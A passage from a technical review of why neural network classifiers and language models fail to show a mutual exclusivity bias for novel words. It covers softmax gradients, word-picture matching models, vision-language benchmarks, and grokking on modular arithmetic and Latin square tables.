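Removing the biases leaves a similar effect in the weights. Training strongly increases a familiar object's weights in the direction of its own word's embedding, while an unused object's weights change much less. A novel word's random embedding points roughly along some of the familiar objects' weights and roughly against others. The familiar objects therefore receive scores that vary widely, and the unused ones receive scores close to 0. Suppose that 45 familiar objects score 2, another 45 score −2, and the ten unused ones score 0. Because softmax takes exponentials, the high scores outweigh the low ones, and the ME score is

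10 / (45e² + 45e⁻² + 10) ≈ 0.03.

A hidden layer can strengthen the effect. With some common activation functions, its activations are never negative, so novel and familiar words can activate the same units but never in opposite directions. Lowering an unused object's weights for familiar words therefore tends to lower that object's score for novel words too.

### How softmax differs from Marcus's output units

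In the networks that Marcus analysed, the update to one output unit's weights did not depend on the targets or activations of the other output units. Softmax removes this independence because it makes each output's probability depend on all the scores. As *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out, the gradients for all the outputs add up to zero. When training lowers some scores, it therefore raises others by the same total amount.

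This coupling works against unused outputs. In the letters-and-colours example, with Marcus's S-shaped outputs all starting at 0.5, the first step would lower white's bias by 0.5 and red's by 0.25. Red's bias falls because red is wrong for three of the four letters. With softmax, white's bias would fall by 0.8 and red's would rise by 0.2. Only softmax moves the two biases in opposite directions, though the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable because the two procedures use different losses.

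Softmax makes outputs compete separately for each input, which is not enough for elimination. In a table with a row for each letter and a column for each colour, softmax makes every row add up to 1 but does not constrain the columns. Elimination also requires every column to add up to 1, so that mapping A to red leaves no red for E. Phillips's normalisation balanced the connections in both directions.

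### One mapping as one example of the rule

A Bayesian learner that considered the one-to-one rule would quickly infer it from the 90 training pairs. But each term of the cross-entropy loss concerns a single pair, so a network can reduce every term to nearly zero by learning each pair separately. It gains nothing on the training data by also learning that no object has two words. All 90 pairs come from one mapping, so the training data contain only one example of how such mappings behave.

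The rule would be useful if the learner had to guess each answer before seeing it. Over 100 pairs, a learner that guesses evenly among all the objects has a total loss of 100 × log 100, or about 461. One that rules out the objects it has already seen and guesses evenly among the rest has a loss of log 100 + log 99 + … + log 1, or about 364, which is almost 1 less per pair. This advantage exists only the first time a pair appears. Even then, gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss on the pair it has just seen, which is no longer new.

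Training on many separate mappings could reward a learner for acquiring the one-to-one rule, because the rule would help with the unseen pairs in each mapping. In a related point about word learning, *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) attributes the success of networks trained on many small grammars to variation between tasks, which lets them learn what the tasks have in common. Ordinary training on one body of text does not divide the data into separate tasks.

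### How long new words and classes keep arriving

Repeated passes through a fixed data set quickly make every input familiar. Gandhi and Lake argued that human learning is more like a single first pass, in which something new can appear at any time. They measured how long new things keep appearing during a first pass through common data sets.

For translation, they used English paired with Vietnamese, German and Czech, in both directions. When a source sentence contained a word that had not occurred before, they checked whether the target sentence did too. The probability that it did stayed above 0.9 for the first 300 to 4,000 sentences and above 0.5 for the first 3,000 to 40,000, depending on the languages. It was always higher than the probability for sentences in general, so a new source word was a useful clue that the target sentence would also contain one.

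The clue is weaker than it looks because Gandhi and Lake did not match individual words, so the new target word could translate something else. Long sentences are also more likely to contain new words in both languages.

For images, they trained classifiers on Omniglot, which has 1,623 classes of handwritten characters, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. They drew the classes from a power law that made the hundredth class 1,000 times rarer than the first. As training proceeded, they compared the share of new classes in the data with the probability the classifier gave them. The table shows how many images it took for each value to fall below a given level.

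| Figure | Below 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new classes in Omniglot | 24,304 | 99,248 | 160,608 |
| Omniglot classifier's probability for them | 2,144 | 22,912 | 43,328 |
| Share of new classes in ImageNet | 1,280 | 8,448 | 111,872 |
| ImageNet classifier's probability for them | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,960 |

The classifiers stopped assigning much probability to new classes far too early, except at the highest level for ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier processed 256 images at a time, so its probability for new classes fell below 0.05 after only 35 weight updates.

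The size of the gap depends on how Gandhi and Lake measured the share of new classes. They describe counting the images not yet used, and rare classes make up more of those images than of the images that would be drawn next under the power law. If they gave each remaining image equal weight, the table overstates how often a new class would appear in training.

They then estimated how much mutual exclusivity would help an Omniglot classifier. Whenever an oracle indicated that an image came from a new class, they added a constant to the scores of all unseen classes. The loss on these images fell as the constant rose from 0 to 5, and larger constants made no further difference. Adding 5 multiplies the odds in favour of the unseen classes by e⁵, or about 148. If those classes had a combined probability of 0.05, this raises it to about 0.89, so a larger constant could add little. The classifier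 still has to choose among the unseen classes, because the constant raises all their scores equally.

Researchers in zero-shot learning, where a classifier must recognise classes from descriptions without training images, had already used a similar correction. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) subtracts a constant from the scores of all familiar classes, a method it calls calibrated stacking. *MADS* (2025) still uses it. Calibrated stacking needs no oracle, but it applies the same correction to every image, so a larger constant improves recognition of new classes and worsens recognition of familiar ones.

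### Whether networks should assume the rule

One objection is that networks should not be biased towards one-to-one mappings. A reviewer of Gandhi and Lake's paper pointed out that many words have synonyms, and that translation often maps several words in one language to one in another. Categories are also nested, so the same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog and a mammal. A network that strictly ruled out every output already paired with another word could not learn any of this.

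Gandhi and Lake agreed that mutual exclusivity will not always help. They proposed that its strength should depend on the data, with a learner relying on it fully for a perfect one-to-one mapping and less when several inputs share an output. They objected to a strong bias in the opposite direction regardless of the data.

Their reply is convincing for the hundred-word task. Even a learner that considered only random functions would give the ten unused objects a combined probability of 0.1. A score close to zero is therefore too low, with or without the one-to-one rule, unless the unused outputs are never the correct answer.

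That last assumption is often reasonable. If an output has never been correct in a billion examples drawn from the same source as the test, it will very rarely be correct in the test. The assumption fails when the test is designed to include the missing cases, or when new ones keep appearing in the real world.

Another reviewer thought that one-hot classification was the wrong task for this kind of network, and noted that Gandhi and Lake's explanation made the result unsurprising. The gradient calculation supports the second point, because the fall in the score follows from the loss and the output layer, and its direction could be predicted without an experiment on 400 networks. But classifiers and language models use the same loss and output layer, so the result matters beyond the toy task. The area chair, who recommended acceptance, acknowledged that the paper offered no fix but thought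 it valuable to expose a limitation that researchers had overlooked.

Some evidence suggests that a bias can depend on the training data. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) found that models trained on two languages had a weaker preference for novel objects than models trained on one. The models learned from speech and images, with a different kind of loss.

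Models trained on text can also learn the opposite of mutual exclusivity. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small language models, with 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, on transcripts of adults talking to children. In a typical test, the model read about a ball and a cup, read that one of them was a ball, and had to name the other. Under mutual exclusivity, naming the ball would make "ball" a less likely name for the second object, but it made the word more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model's size and training. The effect was weaker in better language models but never reversed.

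These models were following a real pattern in their data, because adults repeat themselves when talking to children. The nouns in the test had, on average, a 36 per cent chance of recurring within three sentences. This cause differs from the one in Gandhi and Lake's experiment, because "ball" and "cup" were both familiar outputs for these models. Cacioli suggests that models may need referents, such as images, to develop mutual exclusivity. Gandhi and Lake's networks had an output unit for each referent and still failed, so referents alone are not enough.

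### The same effect in transformers

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that transformers also learn to avoid outputs missing from their training data. They trained ten-layer transformers to solve logic problems with rules such as "if A then B", writing out each step. The vocabulary included 100 symbols that never appeared in training. The models did well with familiar symbols, but when the question contained an unseen symbol, a standard transformer either ignored it or replaced it with a familiar one.

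Lazić and colleagues also found a second problem. Training makes the output weights of unseen symbols nearly identical. For two such symbols, i and j, they proved that one step of gradient descent with weight decay gives

‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ after the step ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ before it.

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r the maximum length of the vector h, and p the highest probability the network gives to either symbol on any training example. The difference shrinks once r²p is smaller than λ. Both symbols are then so improbable that their gradients barely differ, and weight decay gradually removes the difference left by their random starting weights. The proof covers ordinary gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse with AdamW, the variant most commonly used for transformers.

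A collapse of this kind would limit a network even if it had a perfect ME score. If ten unused objects have nearly the same weights, no input can raise one object's score much more than the others', so the network could not map ten novel words to ten different objects.

Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, shows signs of the same problem. Its vocabulary contains 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, with a billion parameters, the vectors of these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy when the symbols were unused tokens, and about 500 when they were adjectives or letters.

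### Protecting unused outputs

Several methods reduce the damage by changing which outputs training can lower. Lazić and colleagues froze the symbols' vectors at their random starting values, which kept them distinct. They also added an attention head that copies symbols from the input. The copying head alone worked when one symbol was unseen and training had used 9,600 different symbols, but it failed when all the symbols in a problem were unseen. Models with frozen vectors could handle unseen symbols, and were more accurate with the copying head.

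*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) had reported a similar benefit for rare words in language models. Training pushes rare words' vectors away from contexts where more common words are correct, and this eventually distorts the common words' vectors too. Freezing the rare words' vectors reduced the distortion, as did blocking only the part of the gradient that causes the push.

In continual learning, where classes arrive over time, researchers often leave absent classes out of the softmax. The networks in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) include only the classes seen so far. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a stricter version that includes only the classes in the current batch of examples, and *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) also uses it.

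The stricter version also helps the network retain classes that it has learned but no longer sees. In a comparison in *FlyPrompt* (2026), one method reached a final accuracy of 57 per cent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, when the softmax included every class seen so far, and 81 per cent when it included only the classes in the current batch.

Freezing and masking both prevent a bias against white, but neither would let a network infer that E goes with white. In the letters-and-colours calculation, leaving white out of the softmax during training keeps white's bias at 0. The other four biases also stay at 0, because each colour's gain from its own letter balances its losses from the other three. The trained network then gives white a probability of 0.2 for E, the same as before training. The result is the same if the output weights are frozen in a network with only an embedding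 and an output layer, because E's embedding doesn't change either.

Training can lower unused outputs without harming later learning. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers*, gave a network many spare outputs from the start and fixed their weights at equal angles. Each spare output received only negative examples until its class arrived. When the network learned handwritten digits two at a time and stored 1,100 earlier images for revision, it reached 96.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.3 per cent for a network that added outputs as needed. Results on photographs were also nearly equal. The bias against unused outputs therefore matters most for guesses made before a class's first examples arrive. Gandhi and Lake noted that nobody had convincingly shown that mutual exclusivity improves a network's later learning.

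### Changing the loss

For a network to favour white, the loss has to penalise giving E a colour that is already used. Jiang and colleagues developed a penalty for SCAN and COGS that does this by discouraging a network from giving one input's answer to another. They also tested it on a small artificial task built from two one-to-one vocabularies. The training data included every word from the first vocabulary on its own, but only some of them followed by a word from the second. In the test, the network had to translate two-word inputs that began with a word that had appeared only on its own in training.

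A transformer translated 62.8 per cent of these pairs correctly. It often translated the first word and ignored the second, because the first word had appeared only on its own in training. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The penalty discouraged the network from giving a pair the same translation as its first word alone.

In this task, unlike Gandhi and Lake's, the network had seen every word and its translation. *Deep daxes* (2020), a response to their experiment, comes closer to their task by using a loss that discourages synonyms when matching novel words with novel objects.

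Jiang and colleagues penalised the probability of a complete wrong answer. When they instead averaged a penalty over all its words, accuracy on COGS fell from 75.9 to 6.2 per cent. The averaged penalty also discouraged correct words, which can make up most of a wrong answer. For example, a network given "jump left twice" may produce the right turns with the wrong verb.

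## Matching novel words to pictures, 2020 to 2026

The classifiers that Gandhi and Lake tested had a fixed output unit for each object, and training could only lower the scores of the unused units. A matching network instead turns a word into one vector and a picture into another and scores how well they fit, so it doesn't need a fixed unit for each object. The score is often the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. When an experimenter asks for "the dax", the network scores the word against each object in view and chooses the object with the highest score.

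The network computes a novel object's vector from its appearance, using weights trained on other pictures. The loss largely determines whether this vector lies closer to the vector for "dax" than a familiar object's vector does. Networks that match words to pictures usually learn from a contrastive loss, which raises the scores of matching pairs and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs.

### Competition between words

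The choice of mismatched pairs matters a great deal, as Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda showed in *Deep daxes*. For a word w and an object o that belong together, they tried two losses and the sum of both:

L(objects) = max(0, 1 − cos(w, o) + cos(w, o′))

L(words) = max(0, 1 − cos(w, o) + cos(w′, o))

Here o′ is a randomly chosen wrong object and w′ is a randomly chosen wrong word. When the word "book" is paired with a book, the loss over objects moves the word "book" away from a wrong object, such as a cat. The loss over words moves the word "cat" away from the book, which discourages the network from giving one object two names.

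Gulordava and colleagues allowed novel items in mismatched pairs but never in matching ones. Training with the loss over words therefore moves "dax" away from familiar objects but not from the novel object. With the loss over objects, training never uses "dax", so its vector keeps its random starting value, like the embeddings of novel words in Gandhi and Lake's networks.

They first trained networks on 620 transcribed utterances to young children, annotated with the objects present. During training, every word in an utterance counted as a match for every object in the scene, so the networks had to learn the right pairs from repeated co-occurrence. In the test, the networks received a novel word with one novel object and two familiar ones.

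### What a speaker would have said

Choosing the best match is only one way to respond. A listener can also reason that a speaker who wanted the book would have said "book". If all the objects in view are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem turns this into

P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object).

Gulordava and colleagues calculated the right-hand side by normalising each object's similarities over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "dax" has a similarity of 0.1 to both a book and a novel object, so the two objects tie on similarity. The word "book" has a similarity of 0.9 to the book and −0.5 to the novel object. If the vocabulary contains only these two words and is normalised with softmax, the probability of "dax" is 0.31 given the book and 0.65 given the novel object. The speaker rule picks the novel object because "book" matches it poorly.

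The table shows how often the networks chose the novel object.

| Mismatched pairs in training | Utterances, best match | Utterances, speaker rule | Photographs, best match | Photographs, speaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Wrong words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Chance | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

Competition between words was enough on the utterances, whether it came from the loss or from the speaker rule, but only the networks trained with both losses did well on photographs. Gulordava and colleagues explain that a network also has to tell the objects apart, which is harder with thousands of photographs than with 22 symbols. The novel objects in the photographs were dogs, and training included no matching pairs with dogs or words for them. But the network that supplied the visual features had already learned to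 classify ImageNet photographs, which include many breeds of dog.

The speaker rule can reverse the failure of an ordinary classifier. In the earlier letters-and-colours calculation, white had a probability of 0.036 given E after ten training steps. Normalising the same scores over the letters instead gives E a probability of 0.27 given white and 0.05 given each of the other colours. If all five colours are equally likely beforehand, white's probability given E rises to 0.56. White's low bias no longer matters, because it lowers every letter's score for white equally. Training is unchanged, so the comparison between letters comes entirely from the choice rule.

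### Words that are not quite novel

If "dax" is used as a wrong name for a book during training, the network is given some of what it would otherwise have to infer. In *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks*, Vong and Lake (2022) object that such a word is no longer truly novel. Any method that creates mismatched pairs by swapping captions between scenes has a milder form of this problem. Describing an earlier model of this kind in *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs*, Vong and Lake (2020) noted that swapping treats a scene's own words as the only ones that fit it, which slightly favours mutual exclusivity.

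In the 2022 experiments, two networks first learned ten pairs of words and objects. Each was then shown a novel word once, with a novel object and a familiar one, and its weights were updated once. Afterwards, both networks preferred the novel object to a randomly chosen familiar one. This doesn't require exclusion, since the novel word had appeared with the novel object and usually not with the familiar one used in the test.

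In the harder test, the choices were the same two objects that had accompanied the word. One network chose the novel object 75 per cent of the time, and the other showed no preference. When Vong and Lake varied the learning rate and the limit on the size of updates, neither network consistently showed mutual exclusivity.

They also simulated an experiment in which people learned some word-object pairs and then saw each new pair only alongside the same old pair. After three presentations, people matched the new word to the new object with high accuracy. One of the networks instead strongly associated both words, old and new, with both objects.

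Ohmer, Franke and König (2021), in *Mutual Exclusivity in Pragmatic Agents*, trained their networks without access to the novel items. Their agents, which combine gradient-based learning with a model of how speakers and listeners reason about each other, still developed the mutual exclusivity bias. In *Reinforcement of Semantic Representations in Pragmatic Agents*, agents without this reasoning did not develop it.

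### Novel spoken words

Researchers can also keep test words out of training by using speech. A written word needs its own embedding, but a network that processes sound can turn any new word into a vector using weights learned from other words.

Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, trained such a network on spoken words and photographs from 13 familiar classes, including elephants, clocks and boats. The loss pushed scores towards 100 for matching pairs and towards 0 for mismatched pairs. Another 20 classes, such as guitars and pianos, never appeared as labelled examples, not even in mismatched pairs. In each of 1,000 test trials, the network received a novel spoken word and chose between a picture of the object the word named and a picture of a familiar object.

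The model chose the novel object 57.3 per cent of the time when all its weights started at random. Pretraining the vision network on unlabelled photographs raised this to 59.3 per cent, and pretraining both the vision and audio networks raised it to 60.3 per cent. Pretraining only the audio network lowered it to 55.9 per cent. All four rates were significantly above the 50 per cent expected by chance, but the preference was much weaker than in children. A different contrastive loss, InfoNCE, gave the strongest result, 63.9 per cent.

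To rule out trivial explanations, Nortje and colleagues changed the word or the pictures. These are the results for the version with both parts pretrained:

| Spoken word | Pictures | Response counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Its own object and a familiar one | Novel object | 60.3% |
| Novel | A different novel object and a familiar one | Novel object | 58.4% |
| Novel | Its own object and a different novel one | Its own object | 49.9% |
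| Familiar | Its own object and a novel one | Familiar object | 82.9% |

The network could not tell a guitar from another novel object, so it had not learned what "guitar" means from guitars in the background of training photographs. It usually chose the familiar picture for a familiar word, so it was not simply choosing novel pictures regardless of the word. The version with random starting weights scored slightly above chance with two novel pictures, at 51.1 per cent, so a little information may have leaked in that case, but its preference for novel over familiar objects was significantly larger.

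### How the preference arises from distances

Nortje and colleagues then compared the network's scores for different kinds of word-picture pairs. Familiar words scored highest with their own objects and lowest with other familiar objects. Novel words fell in between, and on average they scored higher with novel pictures than with familiar ones, even when word and picture did not match. Training had moved the familiar classes far apart, which also shifted the positions of classes the network had never trained on.

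The exceptions fit this explanation. When the network heard "bus" and had to choose between a bus and a boat, it chose the boat 91 per cent of the time, and its vectors for the spoken words "bus" and "boat" were similar. "Cake" and "cat" caused the same kind of error. The network also matched "nautilus" with elephants, which similarity in sound does not explain. In that case, the vectors for both the word and the nautilus pictures lay in unusual positions.

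In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneață and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger pretrained encoders and 19 of the novel classes. They trained each network on one or two of English, French and Dutch. Every network recognised familiar words at least 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the networks chose the novel object.

| Test language | Trained on that language only | With English added | With French added | With Dutch added |
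|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.2% | – | 65.7% | 63.5% |
| French | 67.6% | 66.8% | – | 69.4% |
| Dutch | 67.3% | 63.5% | 65.7% | – |

Five of the six bilingual results are lower than the corresponding monolingual results, but the differences are small, with standard errors between 0.9 and 2.1 points. The report of the significance tests is also confusing, because it describes nine of 18 comparisons as showing a significantly stronger bias in bilingual models, when the argument requires a weaker one.

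To explain the difference, Oneață and colleagues measured how widely the vectors were spread. Each familiar class formed a tight group far from the others, while the novel classes overlapped in the space between the familiar ones. In the bilingual networks, the familiar pictures lay closer together overall, which may have made novel items easier to confuse with them. The researchers call this explanation speculative because it relies on distances within pictures or within speech, whereas the test compares speech with pictures.

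A bilingual network also learns that each object has two names, so a learner that reasons from a rule of one name per object might rely on that rule less. The weaker preference therefore doesn't show which of the two processes is responsible.

### Distance or inference

A learner using the rule infers that "dax" cannot mean the elephant because the elephant already has a name. A network can make the same choice without this inference if it happens to represent novel words as closer to novel pictures than to familiar ones. Bleijlevens and Behne (2024) point out a similar problem in studies of young children, who might choose the novel object simply because they are attracted to something new.

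The controls with spoken words rule out a learned pairing and a general preference for novel pictures. They cannot show whether the network inferred the match, because a network that had only placed novel words and pictures near each other would also pass them all. The similarity scores and the errors with "bus" make this closeness the better explanation for this network's choices.

A more decisive control removes the familiar object, because a preference that depends on excluding that object should then disappear. Cacioli tried this with the small language models that had shown the opposite of mutual exclusivity with familiar nouns. When a sentence introduced a familiar object and one with a made-up name, the models favoured a made-up word over the familiar noun in an average of 2.7 out of eight test items. With the familiar object removed, the average rose to 6.0. The apparent mutual exclusivity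 came from similarity between the embeddings of made-up words rather than from exclusion.

Another useful control would keep the picture the same and change only whether the object has a name. Results with pretrained vision hint at the outcome. Pretraining used unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, which includes guitars and pianos, so it exposed the network to these objects without naming them. The preference for them was slightly stronger with pretrained vision, so it does not depend on an object looking completely new. However, pretraining also improved the network's recognition of familiar objects, which could also have strengthened the preference.

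### Vision-language models

Larger vision-language models, which process pictures and text, can name far more objects. In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) rendered rooms containing everyday toys and 64 kinds of invented object, and asked models to locate "the dax". They reassigned the made-up words to the invented objects for each run, so no model could have learned the pairings in advance.

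They counted only scenes in which a model had recognised the known objects, and scored the balance of right and wrong choices from −1 to 1. The table gives these scores as the share of choices in which the model picked the novel object, excluding cases where it picked neither a known nor a novel object.

| Model | One known object in view | Two known objects in view |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
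| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |

Thai and colleagues emphasise how steeply the models' scores fall when a second known object appears. Part of this fall is expected, because the score for choosing at random would also drop, by 0.33 compared with an average of 0.46 for the models. Even so, only CogVLM showed a clear preference in both conditions. Gemini's result is hard to interpret because the model marked no object in nearly 90 per cent of cases.

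In scenes with two known objects, all six models did better when the prompt listed the objects, for example a dog, a cat and a dax. The picture stayed the same, so the names must have helped. But the list also shows that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which a model would otherwise have to infer through mutual exclusivity.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from five other models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Would you still call this Dax?*. They showed each model a picture with a made-up name, such as a chair captioned "blomwich", and asked it to caption an altered version. All five models used the made-up name least often for known objects and most often for invented ones.

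Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, but the models could prefer "chair" simply because it is a much more common caption for chairs. They also asked one model, Qwen2-VL, whether two completely different objects could share a made-up name. In 30 per cent of cases it answered 6 on a scale where 7 means strong agreement, mostly when the second object was invented. A model that rates made-up words as suitable for strange objects in general would pass a simple test of mutual exclusivity without ruling out familiar objects because they already have names.

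Models released in 2026 have done well on a related test that directly measures how well a model can do using similarity alone. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) showed models one example of a new concept and several pictures that were not examples, then had them classify new pictures. If the example was a cat-shaped creature and the other pictures shared its texture or its pattern, only the shape could define the concept.

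Networks that only compared pictures for similarity reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-6.1 Terra reached 0.89 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.90, while the best open model, a version of Gemma 4, reached 0.67. The gap was widest when texture defined the concept. The similarity networks then scored 0.53 to 0.60, and the two leading models scored 0.91 and 0.93. Similarity alone cannot explain results this high, although the task requires ruling out visual features and does not involve the one-name rule. The prompt told the models that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept, and Ogata and colleagues found that even the leading models benefited substantially from knowing which kinds of feature to consider.

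## Filling in operation tables, 2021 and after

In the experiments with words and pictures, the held-out pairs contained symbols that were new to the network. When a task combines two symbols, however, a network can train on every symbol and still have combinations left to infer. Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers on tables of operations such as addition with some cells left blank, a task they compared to a Sudoku puzzle (*Grokking*, 2022, first presented in 2021). The networks could fill in the blanks, but sometimes only long after they had memorised the rest of the table.

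### Addition modulo 5

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 and 4 give 2. Here ∘ stands for the operation:

| ∘ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to work out from the table how the symbols behave.

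Every row is a one-to-one mapping from column labels to outputs, and every column is a one-to-one mapping from row labels to outputs. If 2 ∘ 3 is the only blank in its row, it can be filled in without any knowledge of addition, because the other cells contain 2, 3, 4 and 1, which leaves only 0.

With many blanks, the one-to-one rule is often not enough. Suppose a learner has seen only seven cells:

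- 0 ∘ 0 = 0, 0 ∘ 1 = 1, 1 ∘ 0 = 1 and 1 ∘ 1 = 2
- 2 ∘ 3 = 0, 2 ∘ 4 = 1 and 3 ∘ 3 = 1

Elimination rules out only 1 for 3 ∘ 4, because 1 already occurs in that row and column. But the four cells on the first line form a rectangle with 0, 1, 1 and 2 at its corners, and the cells on the second line form three corners of another rectangle, with 0, 1 and 1 in the same positions. In an addition table, two rectangles that match at three corners also match at the fourth, so 3 ∘ 4 is 2.

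This regularity comes from the group law. A group is a set with an operation that is associative, so that (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c), and that has an identity element, such as 0 in addition, and an inverse for every element. A table whose rows and columns are all one-to-one is called a Latin square. *Partial associativity and rough approximate groups* (2019) explains that a Latin square is a group table, apart from the names of its rows and columns, exactly when the rectangle rule always holds. With up to four symbols it always does, according to *Non-associative Loops for Holger Bech Nielsen*. With five, it can fail:

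| ∘ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **4** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In this table, rows 0 and 1 and columns 0 and 1 form a rectangle containing 0, 1, 1 and 0. Rows 2 and 4 and columns 3 and 4 form one containing 0, 1, 1 and 3. A learner could still fill in a single blank by elimination, but the rectangle rule would mislead it.

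### Success long after memorisation

Most of Power and colleagues' tables had 97 symbols and more than 9,000 cells. They trained a two-layer transformer on a random share of the cells and tested it on the rest. For division modulo 97, with half the cells in training, the network got nearly all the training cells right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on the held-out cells took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

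The million-step delay is an extreme case from a run without weight decay, included to show how late generalisation can begin. The delay depends strongly on how much of the table is used for training. For a table of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, when training used 25 to 30 per cent of the cells, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes tested.

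The networks also learned x² + y², whose rows are not one-to-one because y and −y give the same output. They never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. A network can therefore fill in blanks without one-to-one rows, but it needs some regularity it can learn.

### Adding angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer computed modular addition. It had placed the symbols on circles and added their angles. For addition modulo 5, the five symbols would be 72° apart, with 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. The method works because adding a full turn doesn't change a position on the circle, just as adding 5 doesn't change the remainder after division by 5.

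If α and β are the angles of the two inputs, a network can obtain the coordinates of their sum from products such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(72° × (a + b − c)). The cosine is 1 for the right answer, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the circle and −0.81 for the other two.

With 97 symbols, neighbours on a circle are only 3.7° apart, so a symbol next to the right answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with the symbols in different orders. Symbols that are close on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

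Nanda and colleagues found that this mechanism developed gradually while held-out accuracy was still low. Accuracy rose suddenly at the end of this process, when further training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism.

### Why weight decay favours the shared mechanism

Once a network has memorised its training cells, the cross-entropy gradient is small, and weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. Memorising takes separate weights for each cell, while the circles use the same weights for the whole table, so they can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights overall. This advantage is smaller when there are fewer training cells to memorise, which fits the longer delays.

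In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) related the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. Plotted against that size, training loss is typically L-shaped and held-out loss U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data perfectly before its weights have shrunk to the middle range, where it generalises. Using this idea, they produced delayed generalisation on images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay on arithmetic. This can't be the whole explanation if the shrinking requires weight decay, because Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without it.

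Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, proved that small weights are enough for generalisation in an idealised case. Their proof concerns networks with one hidden layer that get every training cell right by a fixed margin, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Several such networks may exist, and they could fill in the blanks differently. For addition, and for any other group in which a ∘ b = b ∘ a, even the worst of them approaches 100 per cent held-out accuracy as the table grows. This holds for any fixed share of training cells, however small.

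Gu and colleagues began their proof by constructing a network that adds angles and fills in the whole table. Its weights set an upper limit on those of the smallest solution. The researchers then counted the ways a network within this limit could get a substantial share of the table wrong. There are so few that, with a random training sample, any such network would almost certainly get some training cell wrong too.

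The theorem describes an ideal end point. It does not show that training reaches that point or how long it takes. In experiments with real networks, the share of cells needed for all five runs to reach perfect accuracy fell from 33 per cent with 47 symbols to 20 per cent with 211.

### Latin squares without a group law

A network that adds angles satisfies the one-to-one rule automatically, because changing one input changes the angle of the answer. Success on addition therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the rule itself. Testing that requires operation tables whose rows and columns are one-to-one but which don't follow a group law.

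Gu and colleagues made this comparison with 97 symbols. They created ten versions of the addition table by randomly renaming its rows, columns and outputs, and generated eight random Latin squares. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 30 per cent of the cells. Across 30 runs on the renamed addition tables, the median held-out accuracy was 100 per cent and the lowest was 96.9 per cent. The 24 networks trained on random Latin squares also learned their training cells, but their median held-out accuracy was 0.046 per cent.

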